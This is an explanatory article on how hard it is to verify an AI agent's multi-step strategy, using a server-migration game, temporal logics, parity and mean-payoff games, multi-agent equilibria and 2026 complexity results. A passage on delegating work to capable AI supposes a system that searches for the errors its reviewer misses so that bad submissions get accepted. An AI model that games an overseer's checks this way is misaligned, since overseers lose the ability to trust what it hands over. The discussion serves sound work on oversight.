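# Checking whether an AI agent has a winning strategy: the complexity of verifying multi-step plans

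## Multi-step deployments as games, and how difficulty is measured

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps by taking an action, such as running a command or sending a message, observing what follows, and acting again. Verifying an agent means establishing in advance that its behavior will achieve the intended result, or avoid a harmful one, whatever happens along the way. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for hardware, network protocols and controllers. They usually model it as a game between the agent and its environment, and ask how much computation it takes to determine whether the agent can win. The difficulty ranges from problems that a laptop can solve in a moment to problems that no algorithm can solve.

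### A deployment as a game

A state records everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, such as which files exist, which permissions the agent holds and which messages have arrived. In some states the agent chooses an action, and in others the environment chooses a response. Each choice leads to a new state. The environment is everything the agent does not control, including the network, the users, other programs and failing disks. It counts as a player even if it has no aims, because a guarantee that holds against a hostile opponent also holds against bad luck. A modeller who knows how often disks fail could instead attach probabilities to the responses and ask for success with probability 0.999, but that is a different question and requires different mathematics.

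The history is the sequence of states and actions up to some moment. The horizon is the number of steps the game lasts, which may be infinite for an agent that runs indefinitely. The objective is the condition that the whole course of events must meet to count as a win. A reachability objective requires that something eventually happen, and a safety objective requires that something never happen. A deployment game consists of states, moves, a horizon and an objective.

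Suppose an agent has to move a company's data to a new server. It can back up the data first or start copying straight away, and a fault may interrupt the copying.

| State | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| start | agent | back up → backed up; copy → copying without backup |
| backed up | agent | copy → copying with backup |
| copying with backup | environment | no fault → copied; fault → backed up |
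| copying without backup | environment | no fault → copied; fault → lost |
| copied | agent | switch over → done |
| done | nobody | the game stays here |
| lost | nobody | the game stays here |

The agent wins by reaching "done", so this is a reachability objective. But the table doesn't specify how often a fault may occur, and whether the agent can guarantee a win depends on this. If the environment may cause a fault at every attempt, the agent cannot guarantee reaching "done". An agent with a backup can loop forever between "backed up" and "copying with backup", never losing the data but never finishing, and an agent without a backup loses the data at the first fault.

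In its standard form, the server game therefore allows the environment at most one fault. The state needs an extra bit to record whether the fault has happened, so the table's seven states become eleven reachable combinations. The longest run for an agent that makes a backup takes six moves: back up, copy, fault, copy again, no fault, switch over. Under the weaker assumption that faults eventually stop, but at an unknown time, an agent that backs up and keeps retrying still reaches "done", though with no fixed horizon.

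Any proof about the game proves something only about the model, which includes assumptions about faults. For example, if a real fault can corrupt the backup as well as the copy, the table is wrong, and no computation on it will reveal the error.

### Plans, strategies and policies

A plan is a fixed sequence of actions that does not react to what happens. "Back up, copy, switch over" is a plan, and it fails in the server game. After a fault the agent is back in "backed up", where switching over is not among the possible moves. No other plan does better: the third action has to be "switch over" if the copy succeeded and "copy" if it did not, and a fixed sequence cannot be both. (This depends on details of the model. Suppose a superfluous copy command in "copied" simply had no effect. Then "back up, copy, copy, switch over" would win against one fault.)

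A strategy is a function that maps each history the agent may observe to the agent's next action. In the server game, one strategy is to back up at the start, copy whenever the state is "backed up", and switch over when the state is "copied". This strategy depends only on the current state. Other games require the agent to remember more of the history, and in many the agent sees only part of the state.

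A policy is a strategy in the form that a machine runs. The rule above would fit in a three-line table or a very short program. A trained neural network that always picked the same actions would carry out the same strategy, but it would be stored as a large collection of numerical weights, and nobody can simply read off from them what the network does in each state. The distinction between strategy and policy matters here because how hard a strategy is to check can depend heavily on the form it comes in.

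A winning strategy meets the objective against every behaviour the model allows the environment. Two different questions follow from this definition:

- The checking problem: given a game and a strategy, does this strategy win?
- The existence problem: given a game, does any winning strategy exist?

In the server game, the strategy "copy straight away" is not a winning one, and a single bad course of events is enough to show this: the agent copies, a fault occurs, and the data are lost. This doesn't show that no winning strategy exists, and in this game there is a better one. Conversely, knowing that a winning strategy exists doesn't guarantee that the agent running on the server follows it, since that agent might skip the backup.

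For games that list all their states, the existence problem can be solved by working backwards from the goal, which is far quicker than searching through all strategies. The server game has only two strategies to compare, because only "start" offers the agent a choice. But a game with 30 states that each offer two actions has 2^30 strategies that depend only on the current state, which is more than a billion. Since the quicker method avoids checking them one by one, the number of strategies is a poor guide to the difficulty, and we need a better measure.

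### Writing objectives down

In model checking, a program takes a model of a system and a requirement written as a formula, and determines whether the formula is true of the model. The formula must be written in a language with a precise meaning, and two such languages suit deployment games.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, describes a single course of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Xφ means that φ holds at the next step, Fφ that φ holds now or at some later point, Gφ that φ holds now and at every later point, and φ U ψ that ψ eventually holds and φ holds until then. The agent's objective in the server game is

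F done.

The requirement never to lose the data would be written G ¬lost, where ¬ means "not". LTL is well suited to checking a given strategy. To check one against F done, we fix the agent's moves as the strategy prescribes, leave the environment's moves free, and ask whether the formula is true of every sequence of events that can still occur.

It has no way to express that an agent *can* bring something about. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) in 1997 for that purpose. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the coalition A, a group of one or more players, can enforce φ: its members have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the players outside A do. The existence problem for the server game becomes

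⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F done.

If at most one fault can occur, this formula is true at "start" but false at "copying without backup" if the fault has not yet occurred. With unlimited faults it is false at "start" too, although ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G ¬lost is true there because the agent can still protect the data. The formula ⟨⟨agent, environment⟩⟩ F done is true in both versions because the environment is part of the coalition and can choose not to cause faults, so it shows only that the task can succeed.

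In ATL, every temporal operator must come directly after a ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩. The condition "if faults eventually stop, then the agent reaches done" puts several temporal operators after a single ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩, so it needs ATL*, a richer logic without this restriction. Richer logics can express more realistic objectives, but checking them usually takes more computation.

### How complexity theory measures difficulty

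In complexity theory, a problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, called instances. The problem "Given a game and a strategy, does the strategy win?" has one instance for each pair of a game and a strategy. Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how the computing time or memory needed to solve it grows with n, the length of the instance's description. The form of the description matters because a compact description, built from variables and rules, may represent exponentially more states than an explicit one of the same length, which lists every state.

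P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in at most about n^k steps on an input of size n, for some fixed k. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, where the number of steps may grow like 2 raised to a polynomial in n. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n has 31 digits.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" instances have short certificates, meaning evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Suppose someone at Meta asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster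 than trying all the groups. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" instances have short certificates. A fault that ruins a strategy is a certificate of this kind, because a single bad course of events proves that the strategy does not win.

PSPACE limits an algorithm to a polynomial amount of memory but doesn't limit its running time. Many games with a polynomial number of moves fall into this class even when the number of possible courses of events is exponential, because an algorithm can explore them one at a time, reusing the same memory and storing only the current one. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Its "yes" instances have certificates that can be exponentially long and can take exponential time to check. A complete table of actions for a game with exponentially many states could be such a certificate.

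Undecidable problems are harder than all of these. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm halts with the correct answer on every instance, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is Alan Turing's 1936 halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Such a translation is called a reduction. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin gave the first example in the early 1970s, when they proved that SAT is complete for NP. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), considers this a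 better reason to believe that P differs from NP than the long record of failed attempts to find such an algorithm, though still not a proof.

### Which classes differ

Each class in the following chain contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ NEXP

The class coNP also lies between P and PSPACE. What a completeness result is worth depends on which of these inclusions are strict.

P and EXPTIME are known to differ. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that algorithms can solve more problems when given more time. In the core of their argument, an exponential-time algorithm takes the text of any polynomial-time program, runs that program on its own text, and gives the opposite answer. (Padding the input ensures that there is enough time for the simulation.) Its answer therefore differs from every polynomial-time program's answer on at least one input, so no polynomial-time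 program can solve the same problem. It follows, without further assumptions, that no EXPTIME-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Chess on an n-by-n board is one such problem, as Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981.

Whether P equals NP is open, and so is whether P equals PSPACE. Since P and EXPTIME differ, at least one of the inclusions from P to NP, NP to PSPACE, and PSPACE to EXPTIME must be strict, but nobody has shown which. There are similar gaps between larger classes. Even for PSPACE and NEXP, Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, says only that they are believed to differ. A problem about strategies that is complete for NP or PSPACE therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP or P equals PSPACE, respectively.

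### What changed in 2026

AI systems settled many open problems in theoretical computer science in the autumn of 2026, so we should specify what happened to the assumptions behind these hardness results.

The most relevant conjecture this undermines is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of clauses with at most three variables each. Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Hundreds of later papers used this conjecture to derive precise lower bounds for other problems.

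The conjecture is false. OpenAI gave the refutation in a preprint with the plain title *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, revised on October 25, 2026, and made it public the next day in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic released a paper of its own, dated October 26. OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and even counts the satisfying assignments. Apart from polynomial factors, its running time is

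2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, which refutes the hypothesis. But it grows only slightly more slowly, and the speedup doesn't carry over to every problem in NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't improve on what was already known for the travelling salesman problem. That problem reduces to 3SAT, like everything else in NP, but the reduction creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears.

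P versus NP is still open, and a slightly subexponential algorithm for 3SAT is still far from polynomial. Gasarch also reports, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), that both Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications, and it does not settle the original question. Fortnow's post of December 3, a few days later, still calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that the classes differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". One reader objected in the comments that AI may soon do centuries of research in months, and that mathematicians have eventually solved other problems that once looked as hopeless. After this autumn's results, it is hard to be confident in either forecast.

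The refutation of ETH does not affect proofs that the existence of a strategy is an NP-complete problem, because those proofs never relied on ETH. Only the finer estimates of difficulty need repair. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to repair them using an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The paper proves that this conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this claim.

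Suppose a reduction turns a 3SAT formula of size s, counting variables and clauses, into a game with a description of length about s². ETH would imply that solving games of length N takes at least 2^(c√N) steps for some constant c > 0. The older Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves them in 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) steps, where ε > 0 can be arbitrarily small. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, and what happened to ETH is a reason to be a little less confident in it than a year ago.

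### What a hardness result leaves open

All these statements describe growth as n increases without limit, so they don't tell us how long an algorithm takes at any particular size. The refutation of ETH is an extreme example. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the size from which the new method would beat the best earlier ones. For general 3SAT the estimate was about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and improvements lowered it to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9). The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so the refutation doesn't make any practical formula easier to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method used in practical SAT solvers.

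Completeness is also a statement about the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete and P differs from NP, then every algorithm that always answers correctly is slow on *some* instances. It doesn't follow that those instances are common, or that they include the games that come up in practice. The proofs usually construct special instances. A reduction turns an arbitrary formula into a game that the agent can win exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and that game may look nothing like a server migration. Fortnow makes the same point about P and NP in general, which could differ even if SAT solvers and neural networks handle the problems people care about, or be equal because of an algorithm too slow to use.

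A complexity class describes a family of games, so a single game does not have one. The proof that chess on an n-by-n board is hard does not determine how hard it is to solve chess on the ordinary 8-by-8 board. The server game has eleven reachable states, so a person can solve it by hand, whatever the complexity class of the general problem.

If the complexity classes in question differ, a hardness theorem rules out any single efficient method that works for every deployment the model can represent. A proof may still be possible for a particular deployment, and a developer may be able to redesign the task to make that proof easy, for instance by removing the option to copy without a backup. Even a problem in P may take too long to solve when the explicit list of states is too long to write down. If a sound checker runs out of time on a hard instance, it returns no answer rather than a wrong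 one, and the developer learns nothing about the agent.

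## Checking a given strategy compared with deciding whether one exists

If the agent always sees the complete state and the game is given as an explicit list of states and moves, the easiest thing to check is a fixed plan in a deterministic environment. The work increases with the number of situations the environment can produce.

### Running a plan and searching every outcome

In a deterministic world, every action has exactly one result, so a checker can verify a plan by running it. If no faults can occur in the server game, the plan "back up, copy, switch over" leads from "start" to "done", and the checker confirms this by looking up one result per action.

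With at most one fault, checking a single run is no longer enough. The checker can instead keep track of the set of all states the game may have reached. After "back up", this set contains only "backed up". After "copy" and the environment's response, it contains "copied", if no fault occurred, and "backed up" with the fault already used. The plan fails, as before, because "switch over" is not available in "backed up". In the variant where a superfluous copy command has no effect, "back up, copy, copy, switch over" passes the same check, because the second "copy" leaves only versions of "copied" in the set and "switch over" leads from all of them to "done". The same method handles an uncertain starting state. If nobody knows whether a backup already exists, the checker begins with the set containing both "start" and "backed up".

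A plan with 40 points at which a fault may occur can unfold in up to 2^40 ways, about a trillion. The checker tracks only the set of possible states after each step, so it handles all the ways of reaching the same state together. The set never has more members than the game has states, so the total work is at most proportional to the length of the plan times the number of moves in the game.

A strategy reacts to what happens, so the checker must examine the agent's move in every situation that can arise. If the strategy uses memory, a situation is a game state paired with a memory state. Starting from the initial pair, the checker follows the strategy's move on the agent's turn and every possible move on the environment's turn. For a safety objective, it searches for a pair in which the forbidden event has happened. For a reachability objective, it searches for a path that never reaches the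 goal, which in a finite graph means a path that ends in a dead end or a loop.

One strategy is to back up and then copy until the copy succeeds. With at most one fault, this strategy can lead to nine of the eleven states, and there is no loop before "done", so it wins. With unlimited faults, the search finds the loop between "backed up" and "copying with backup", which is a complete counterexample. The search visits each pair of memory state and game state at most once, so a strategy with ten memory states in a game with a million states requires at most ten million visits, which a computer can handle routinely.

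### Working backwards from the goal

The quicker way to decide whether any winning strategy exists, working backwards from the goal, is called backward induction. It computes the set of states from which the agent can force the game to reach the goal, which game theorists call the attractor of the goal:

- W₀ contains the goal states.
- Wᵢ₊₁ contains everything in Wᵢ, every agent state with *at least one* move into Wᵢ, and every environment state with *all* its moves into Wᵢ.
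- The computation stops when a step adds nothing.

In the server game with at most one fault, it runs as follows.

| Step | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | done (fault used or unused) | this is the goal |
| 1 | copied (fault used or unused) | the agent can switch over |
| 2 | copying with backup, fault used | no second fault can occur, so the copy succeeds |
| 3 | backed up, fault used | the agent can copy |
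| 4 | copying with backup, fault unused | both responses lead to states already in the set |
| 5 | backed up, fault unused | the agent can copy |
| 6 | start | the agent can back up |

Step 7 adds nothing to the set. The agent can win from "start", which step 6 added because the longest run takes six moves. Only "copying without backup" and "lost" are not in the set.

With unlimited faults, the computation stops at step 2. Step 1 adds "copied". Step 2 cannot add "copying with backup", because a fault leads from there to "backed up", which is not in the set. No other state qualifies either, so the winning set contains only "done" and "copied", and "start" is not winning.

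The computation also produces the strategies. In a winning state, the agent picks a move to a state that entered the set at an earlier step. The step number then falls with every move until it reaches zero at the goal. From a state outside the set, the agent cannot move into the set and the environment can always avoid it, so the environment can keep the game away from the goal forever. Exactly one player therefore has a winning strategy from each state, and that strategy is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current state.

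A good implementation processes each move only once. For every environment state, it keeps a count of the moves that still lead outside the set. For a safety objective, we compute the states from which the environment can force the forbidden event, and the agent wins from all the others. In the server game with unlimited faults, the environment can force "lost" only from "copying without backup" and from "lost" itself, so an agent that begins in "start" can protect the data. A model checker for ATL runs this kind of computation for each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in the formula, and its running time is proportional to the number of moves times the length of the formula.

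For these objectives, deciding whether a winning strategy exists takes about as much work as checking one. A developer with an explicit game might as well compute a winning strategy and install it. The developer still needs the check if the server runs something else, such as a trained network.

### Objectives about what happens infinitely often

Suppose only that faults eventually stop. The agent should then win if it reaches "done" *or* if infinitely many faults occur, since the environment has then broken the assumption. No finite part of a run shows whether infinitely many faults will occur, so this is neither a reachability nor a safety objective.

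A parity game can express it. Each state has a natural number called its priority, and the agent wins an infinite run if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. In the server game, we can give priority 2 to "done" and "backed up" and priority 1 to every other state. The agent then wins a run that stays in "done", because the largest recurring priority is 2. The same is true of a run that keeps returning to "backed up" forever, which requires infinitely many faults. The agent loses a run that ends in "lost", because the largest recurring priority is 1.

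Wiesław Zielonka's 1998 algorithm solves parity games by repeatedly computing attractors. In this example, it first computes the states from which the agent can force a visit to priority 2, which are all except "copying without backup" and "lost". The environment wins from those two, so the algorithm removes them. It would also remove any other state from which the environment could force the game into them, but there are none, because at "start" the agent can back up instead. From all the remaining states the agent can keep returning to priority 2, so it wins from "start". In larger games the algorithm calls itself on smaller parts of the game, and in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially.

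In a parity game, whichever player can win can do so with a memoryless strategy. This puts the existence problem in NP, because a table with one action per state is a short certificate for "yes". A checker fixes the agent's moves and searches the remaining graph for a reachable loop whose largest priority is odd, which takes polynomial time. A table for the environment is a certificate for "no", so the problem is also in coNP. For decades nobody knew whether it was in P. In 2017 Cristian Calude and four colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm that runs in roughly n^(log n) time. This is much less than exponential, but for a thousand states it is about 10^30.

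### Parity and mean-payoff games are now in P

The question was related to two other well-known problems, solving mean-payoff games and solving simple stochastic games. In a mean-payoff game, every move has a number, such as a cost or a profit, and one player tries to raise the long-run average while the other tries to lower it. In a simple stochastic game, some moves are random, and the agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching a goal. Any parity game with n states becomes a mean-payoff game if each move from a state with priority p is assigned the number (−n)^p. A loop visits at most n different states, so the numbers for its largest priority outweigh all the others combined, and the average is positive exactly when that priority is even.

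In October 2026 the best general bounds were still quasi-polynomial. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results as of October 7, lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a similar bound for simple stochastic games with a more general method. In these games, an equation relates each state's value to the values of its neighbours, and solving the game means finding values that satisfy all the equations at once. Such a solution is called a fixed point because substituting it into the right-hand sides of the equations gives the same values back. Repeated substitution converges to it but can take exponentially many rounds. Soleymani and Farina instead enclose the solution in a cube and shrink each side by an eighth per round. They also note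 that a polynomial-time method for fixed points of this type would put simple stochastic games in P, along with the stochastic versions of mean-payoff and parity games.

In November that method arrived. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, adapted a construction from an OpenAI preprint on linear programming and proved that it approximates these fixed points in polynomial time. They use it to solve mean-payoff games exactly. Their algorithm keeps one strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees against the best possible reply. The true value lies between the two guarantees. Each round improves the strategies so that the largest gap shrinks by at least half, and the number of rounds before it reaches zero is polynomial, however large the payoffs are. (The algorithm works with payoffs that lose a little of their weight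 at each step, and a final argument transfers the result to long-run averages.)

Deterministic mean-payoff games are therefore in P, and so are parity games. For games with k chance states, Lu and colleagues give a bound of N^(O(2^k)), where N is the size of the game, so their own algorithm is polynomial only if k is fixed. For unlimited k, they cite only OpenAI's quasi-polynomial result. But Soleymani and Farina needed the fixed-point method that Lu and colleagues provide, so the two papers together put simple stochastic games in P too. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information among the month's news.

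This does not yet give developers a faster tool. Lu and colleagues prove a bound on the number of steps in the fixed-point search that grows like d^60, where d is the number of unknown values. The server game has d = 11, and 11^60 is about 3 × 10^62. Zielonka's algorithm solves that game in a few lines, although its worst case is exponential.

Until November, mean-payoff games were among the clearest examples of a gap between checking a strategy and finding one. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) describes how to check in polynomial time whether a pair of strategies is optimal, by computing the best reply to each strategy and seeing whether it does better than the other strategy in the pair. The paper also proves that finding optimal strategies is as hard as solving the game from scratch, even for someone who knows the value of every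 state or has an optimal strategy for the opponent. The proof still stands, but all these tasks can now be done in polynomial time, so the gap it seemed to reveal, which nobody had ever proved was real, has closed.

The same paper notes that a best reply to an optimal opponent need not be an optimal strategy. In the server game with one fault, the environment cannot stop a careful agent from winning, so from "start" an environment that never causes a fault does as well in the worst case as any other, and is therefore optimal. "Copy straight away" beats that environment, yet it is not a winning strategy. Testing an agent against one opponent, even an optimal one, therefore cannot replace checking it against all of them.

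### Objectives in temporal logic

An LTL formula can combine many conditions, for example that every request gets an answer, that no file disappears, and that the agent stops if a user tells it to. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) summarises the standard method for solving games whose winning condition is an LTL formula. The method translates the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads the run state by state and assigns a priority at each step. Combining this automaton with the game graph gives a parity game.

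The high complexity comes from translating the formula into a machine. A machine that tracks which parts of the formula still have to come true may need exponentially many states. It is also nondeterministic, meaning it may guess how the run will continue, for instance that no further request will arrive. A strategy has to act before the future is known, so the machine must be made deterministic, which can increase its size exponentially again. The resulting algorithm takes doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^m) for a formula of length m, which is a 309-digit number when m = 10.

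Checking a given strategy avoids the second exponential. The strategy fixes the agent's actions, so checking only requires finding one bad run, which a nondeterministic algorithm can do by guessing. The checking problem is complete for PSPACE, and the existence problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. These classes are known to differ, so checking is provably easier here than deciding existence. The results on parity games do not narrow this gap, because the parity game itself is so large. In both problems, however, the extra complexity comes from the formula. If the formula is short and fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of states.

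### Several agents with goals of their own

A deployment may involve several agents whose goals are not purely opposed. The usual solution for such games is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile (one strategy per agent) in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The checking problem is then whether a given profile is an equilibrium, and the existence problem is whether an equilibrium of the desired kind exists.

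Rajasekaran and Vardi (2022) studied agents whose goals must come true after finitely many steps, with no fixed limit on how many, in *Verification and Realizability in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Systems*. A designer names a set of "good" agents and looks for an equilibrium in which exactly these agents reach their goals. A finite automaton describes each goal. The automaton may be deterministic, with one next state for each input; nondeterministic, accepting if at least one sequence of guesses succeeds; or alternating, which can also require several branches to all succeed. Each kind can be exponentially smaller than an equivalent automaton of the kind before it.

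| Type of goal automaton | Checking a given profile | Deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| nondeterministic | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| alternating | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Shorter goal descriptions make the existence problem harder but don't change the complexity class of the checking problem. With deterministic automata, checking is no easier than deciding existence, judging by complexity class alone. Both problems are hard because each state of the whole system combines one automaton state per agent, so the number of possible system states grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, 20 agents with ten states each have 10^20 possible combinations.

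Checking is harder still in the games studied in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026). Each agent has a set of states to reach, some moves are random, and the game is limited to a fixed number of steps. The input gives this number in binary, so 30 digits are enough for a billion steps. An equilibrium always exists in these games, and backward induction from the last step computes one in exponential time. Checking whether a given profile is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case it takes about as long as computing an equilibrium from scratch.

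Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium, but it is easier to check. It requires the strategies to be best replies after *every* history, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed the profile. Checking it takes only polynomial memory. The checker can test one-step deviations, because the profile is supposed to be optimal from the next step on. A Nash equilibrium need not be optimal after a deviation, so the checker has to compute the best long deviation, step by step from the end. Rajasekaran and Vardi similarly explain the difference by noting that the subgame-perfect check splits into parts that can run in parallel, while the Nash check contains steps that must follow one another. A developer might therefore do well to demand more of a strategy than the task requires, if the additional property makes the check easier.

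The widest gap between the two problems appears in stochastic games without a time limit. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) studies such games where each agent maximises the probability of satisfying its own LTL formula. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether some equilibrium satisfies a further LTL formula with probability 1. The proof needs only three players, while an earlier one needed nine. It constructs a game that has a suitable equilibrium exactly when a given two-counter machine runs forever. A two-counter machine is a simple program that can only increase, decrease and test two whole numbers, but it can imitate any computer, so no algorithm can decide whether it halts.

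Checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium remains decidable in these games, in doubly exponential time. When every agent's strategy is a finite machine, the game becomes a finite random process. A checker can then compute each agent's highest probability of achieving its goal against the others' strategies and compare it with the probability under the profile. A computer could check all finite profiles this way and would eventually find a suitable one if any exists. But while the search has found nothing, there is no general way to tell whether it ever will, and it cannot find equilibria that need infinite memory. If every strategy must be memoryless, the existence problem becomes decidable and both problems are PSPACE-complete.

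### Whether verification is easier than generation

These results bear on a common argument about delegating work to AI systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them. The argument has three steps:

1. It generally takes less work to check a proposed solution than to find one.
2. This is also true of the work we want AI systems to do.
3. Overseers can therefore delegate work that they could not do themselves, and accept only what passes their checks.

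NP is the usual model for the premise that a solution can be easier to check than to find. For example, a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other is quick to check but hard to find.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the first premise with a simple example. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a given program halts. Generation is easier than verification for halting because the writer can choose any program that halts, while the verifier has to handle every program someone might submit.

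One reply is that the verifier doesn't have to handle every program. It can reject a confusing submission and ask for either a different program or a proof that this one halts. A program without loops or recursive calls obviously halts, and an author who knows why a more complicated program halts can write down the reason. On this view, the example leaves out the certificate, which is what makes checking easy in NP. Similarly, a buyer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high would find it very difficult to measure a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but can just ask for a higher one.

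I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it depends on conditions that the halting example hides.

The AI system must be able to find an acceptable solution with evidence that the verifier can follow. The check must also be sound, meaning that it never accepts a bad solution. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly accepts one bad submission in a hundred. If a system that produces only bad submissions gets a hundred attempts, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A system that searches for the kinds of errors the reviewer misses needs fewer attempts. If the check is sound, further attempts take more time but can't get a bad solution accepted.

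Security flaws illustrate the remaining disagreement. If someone points out a specific flaw in a program, confirming it is usually easy, and AI systems can help by searching for flaws. Confirming that a program has no flaws is a different task because it involves every input an attacker might choose, so finding and repairing many flaws is not enough. Similarly, a claim that a strategy wins covers everything the environment may do, so one course of events in which the strategy fails refutes the claim, even after many in which it succeeds.

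The first premise therefore holds for only some deployment games. Checking is easier than deciding existence for LTL objectives, about equally hard for reachability in an explicit game, and as hard as computing an equilibrium from scratch in the finite-horizon games with random moves. The option to reject helps most when the developer can insist on a convenient form. In the server game, a developer could accept only a table with one action per state and would lose nothing, because a memoryless winning strategy exists.

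### When a winning strategy is too large to hand over

In other games such a table is not enough. A strategy that depends on the history may need a separate entry for each history, but an NP-style certificate must have polynomial length. If the environment chooses between two responses at each of 30 turns, there are 2^30 histories. The table stays small only if the strategy takes the same action after many of them.

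Żyndul (2026) gives examples in which they do not, even though the game has an explicit list of states and ends quickly. A play stops as soon as it returns to a state it has already visited, so with n states it lasts at most n moves. Each move carries a number, and the agent wins if the average over the whole play is at least zero. If the agent controls every state, the problem is NP-complete, and a winning play is a certificate that can be checked by adding up its numbers. If the environment controls some of the states, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and the agent may need exponentially many memory states.

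The proof of PSPACE-hardness, which turns a logical formula into a game, shows why the agent has to remember earlier choices. The players first take turns setting variables to true or false, each time by moving through one of two states. The environment then picks a clause of the formula, and the agent has to pick a variable setting that makes the clause true. If the play has already passed through the corresponding state, it stops with a total of zero and the agent wins. Otherwise it continues along a move that costs 1, and the agent loses. The right pick depends on the earlier choices, and if the environment controls 50 variables, its choices alone have 2^50 possible combinations.

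An algorithm can still decide who wins using polynomial memory, by exploring the possible plays one at a time. It can therefore establish that a winning strategy exists without storing all of it. A "yes" answer gives the developer nothing to inspect, although a prover may be able to supply evidence of winning that is shorter than the full table.

Writing the strategy as a program instead of a table makes it short again, but harder to check. Consider a program that runs this exhaustive search before every move and then plays a winning move if there is one. The program is a page long, and it wins exactly when some winning strategy exists. Checking whether it wins a given game is therefore the same problem as deciding whether a winning strategy exists.

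## How compact descriptions and hidden information raise the cost

Backward induction is fast when someone can list every state of the game and the agent can see which state it is in, but few deployments meet both conditions. Deciding whether a winning strategy exists can take exponential time when the game is given as a compact description instead of a list of states, and hidden information can make the problem undecidable.

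### Short descriptions of very large games

Suppose an agent has to migrate ten servers instead of one, and each server is in one of the seven states of the original table. A joint state records the states of all ten, so there are 7^10 = 282,475,249 joint states. The description stays short because it needs only ten variables with seven values each, the rules for one server, and a few rules that link the servers, such as a rule that server 4 may switch over only after server 3. Twenty servers need a description about twice as long, but they have about 8 × 10^16 joint states. A computer that processed a billion joint states per second would take about two and a half years to go through them all. Researchers call this growth in the number of states the state explosion.

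Backward induction takes time proportional to the number of moves in the game. A system of k servers has 7^k joint states, but the length of its description grows only in proportion to k. The algorithm's running time is therefore polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the length of the description.

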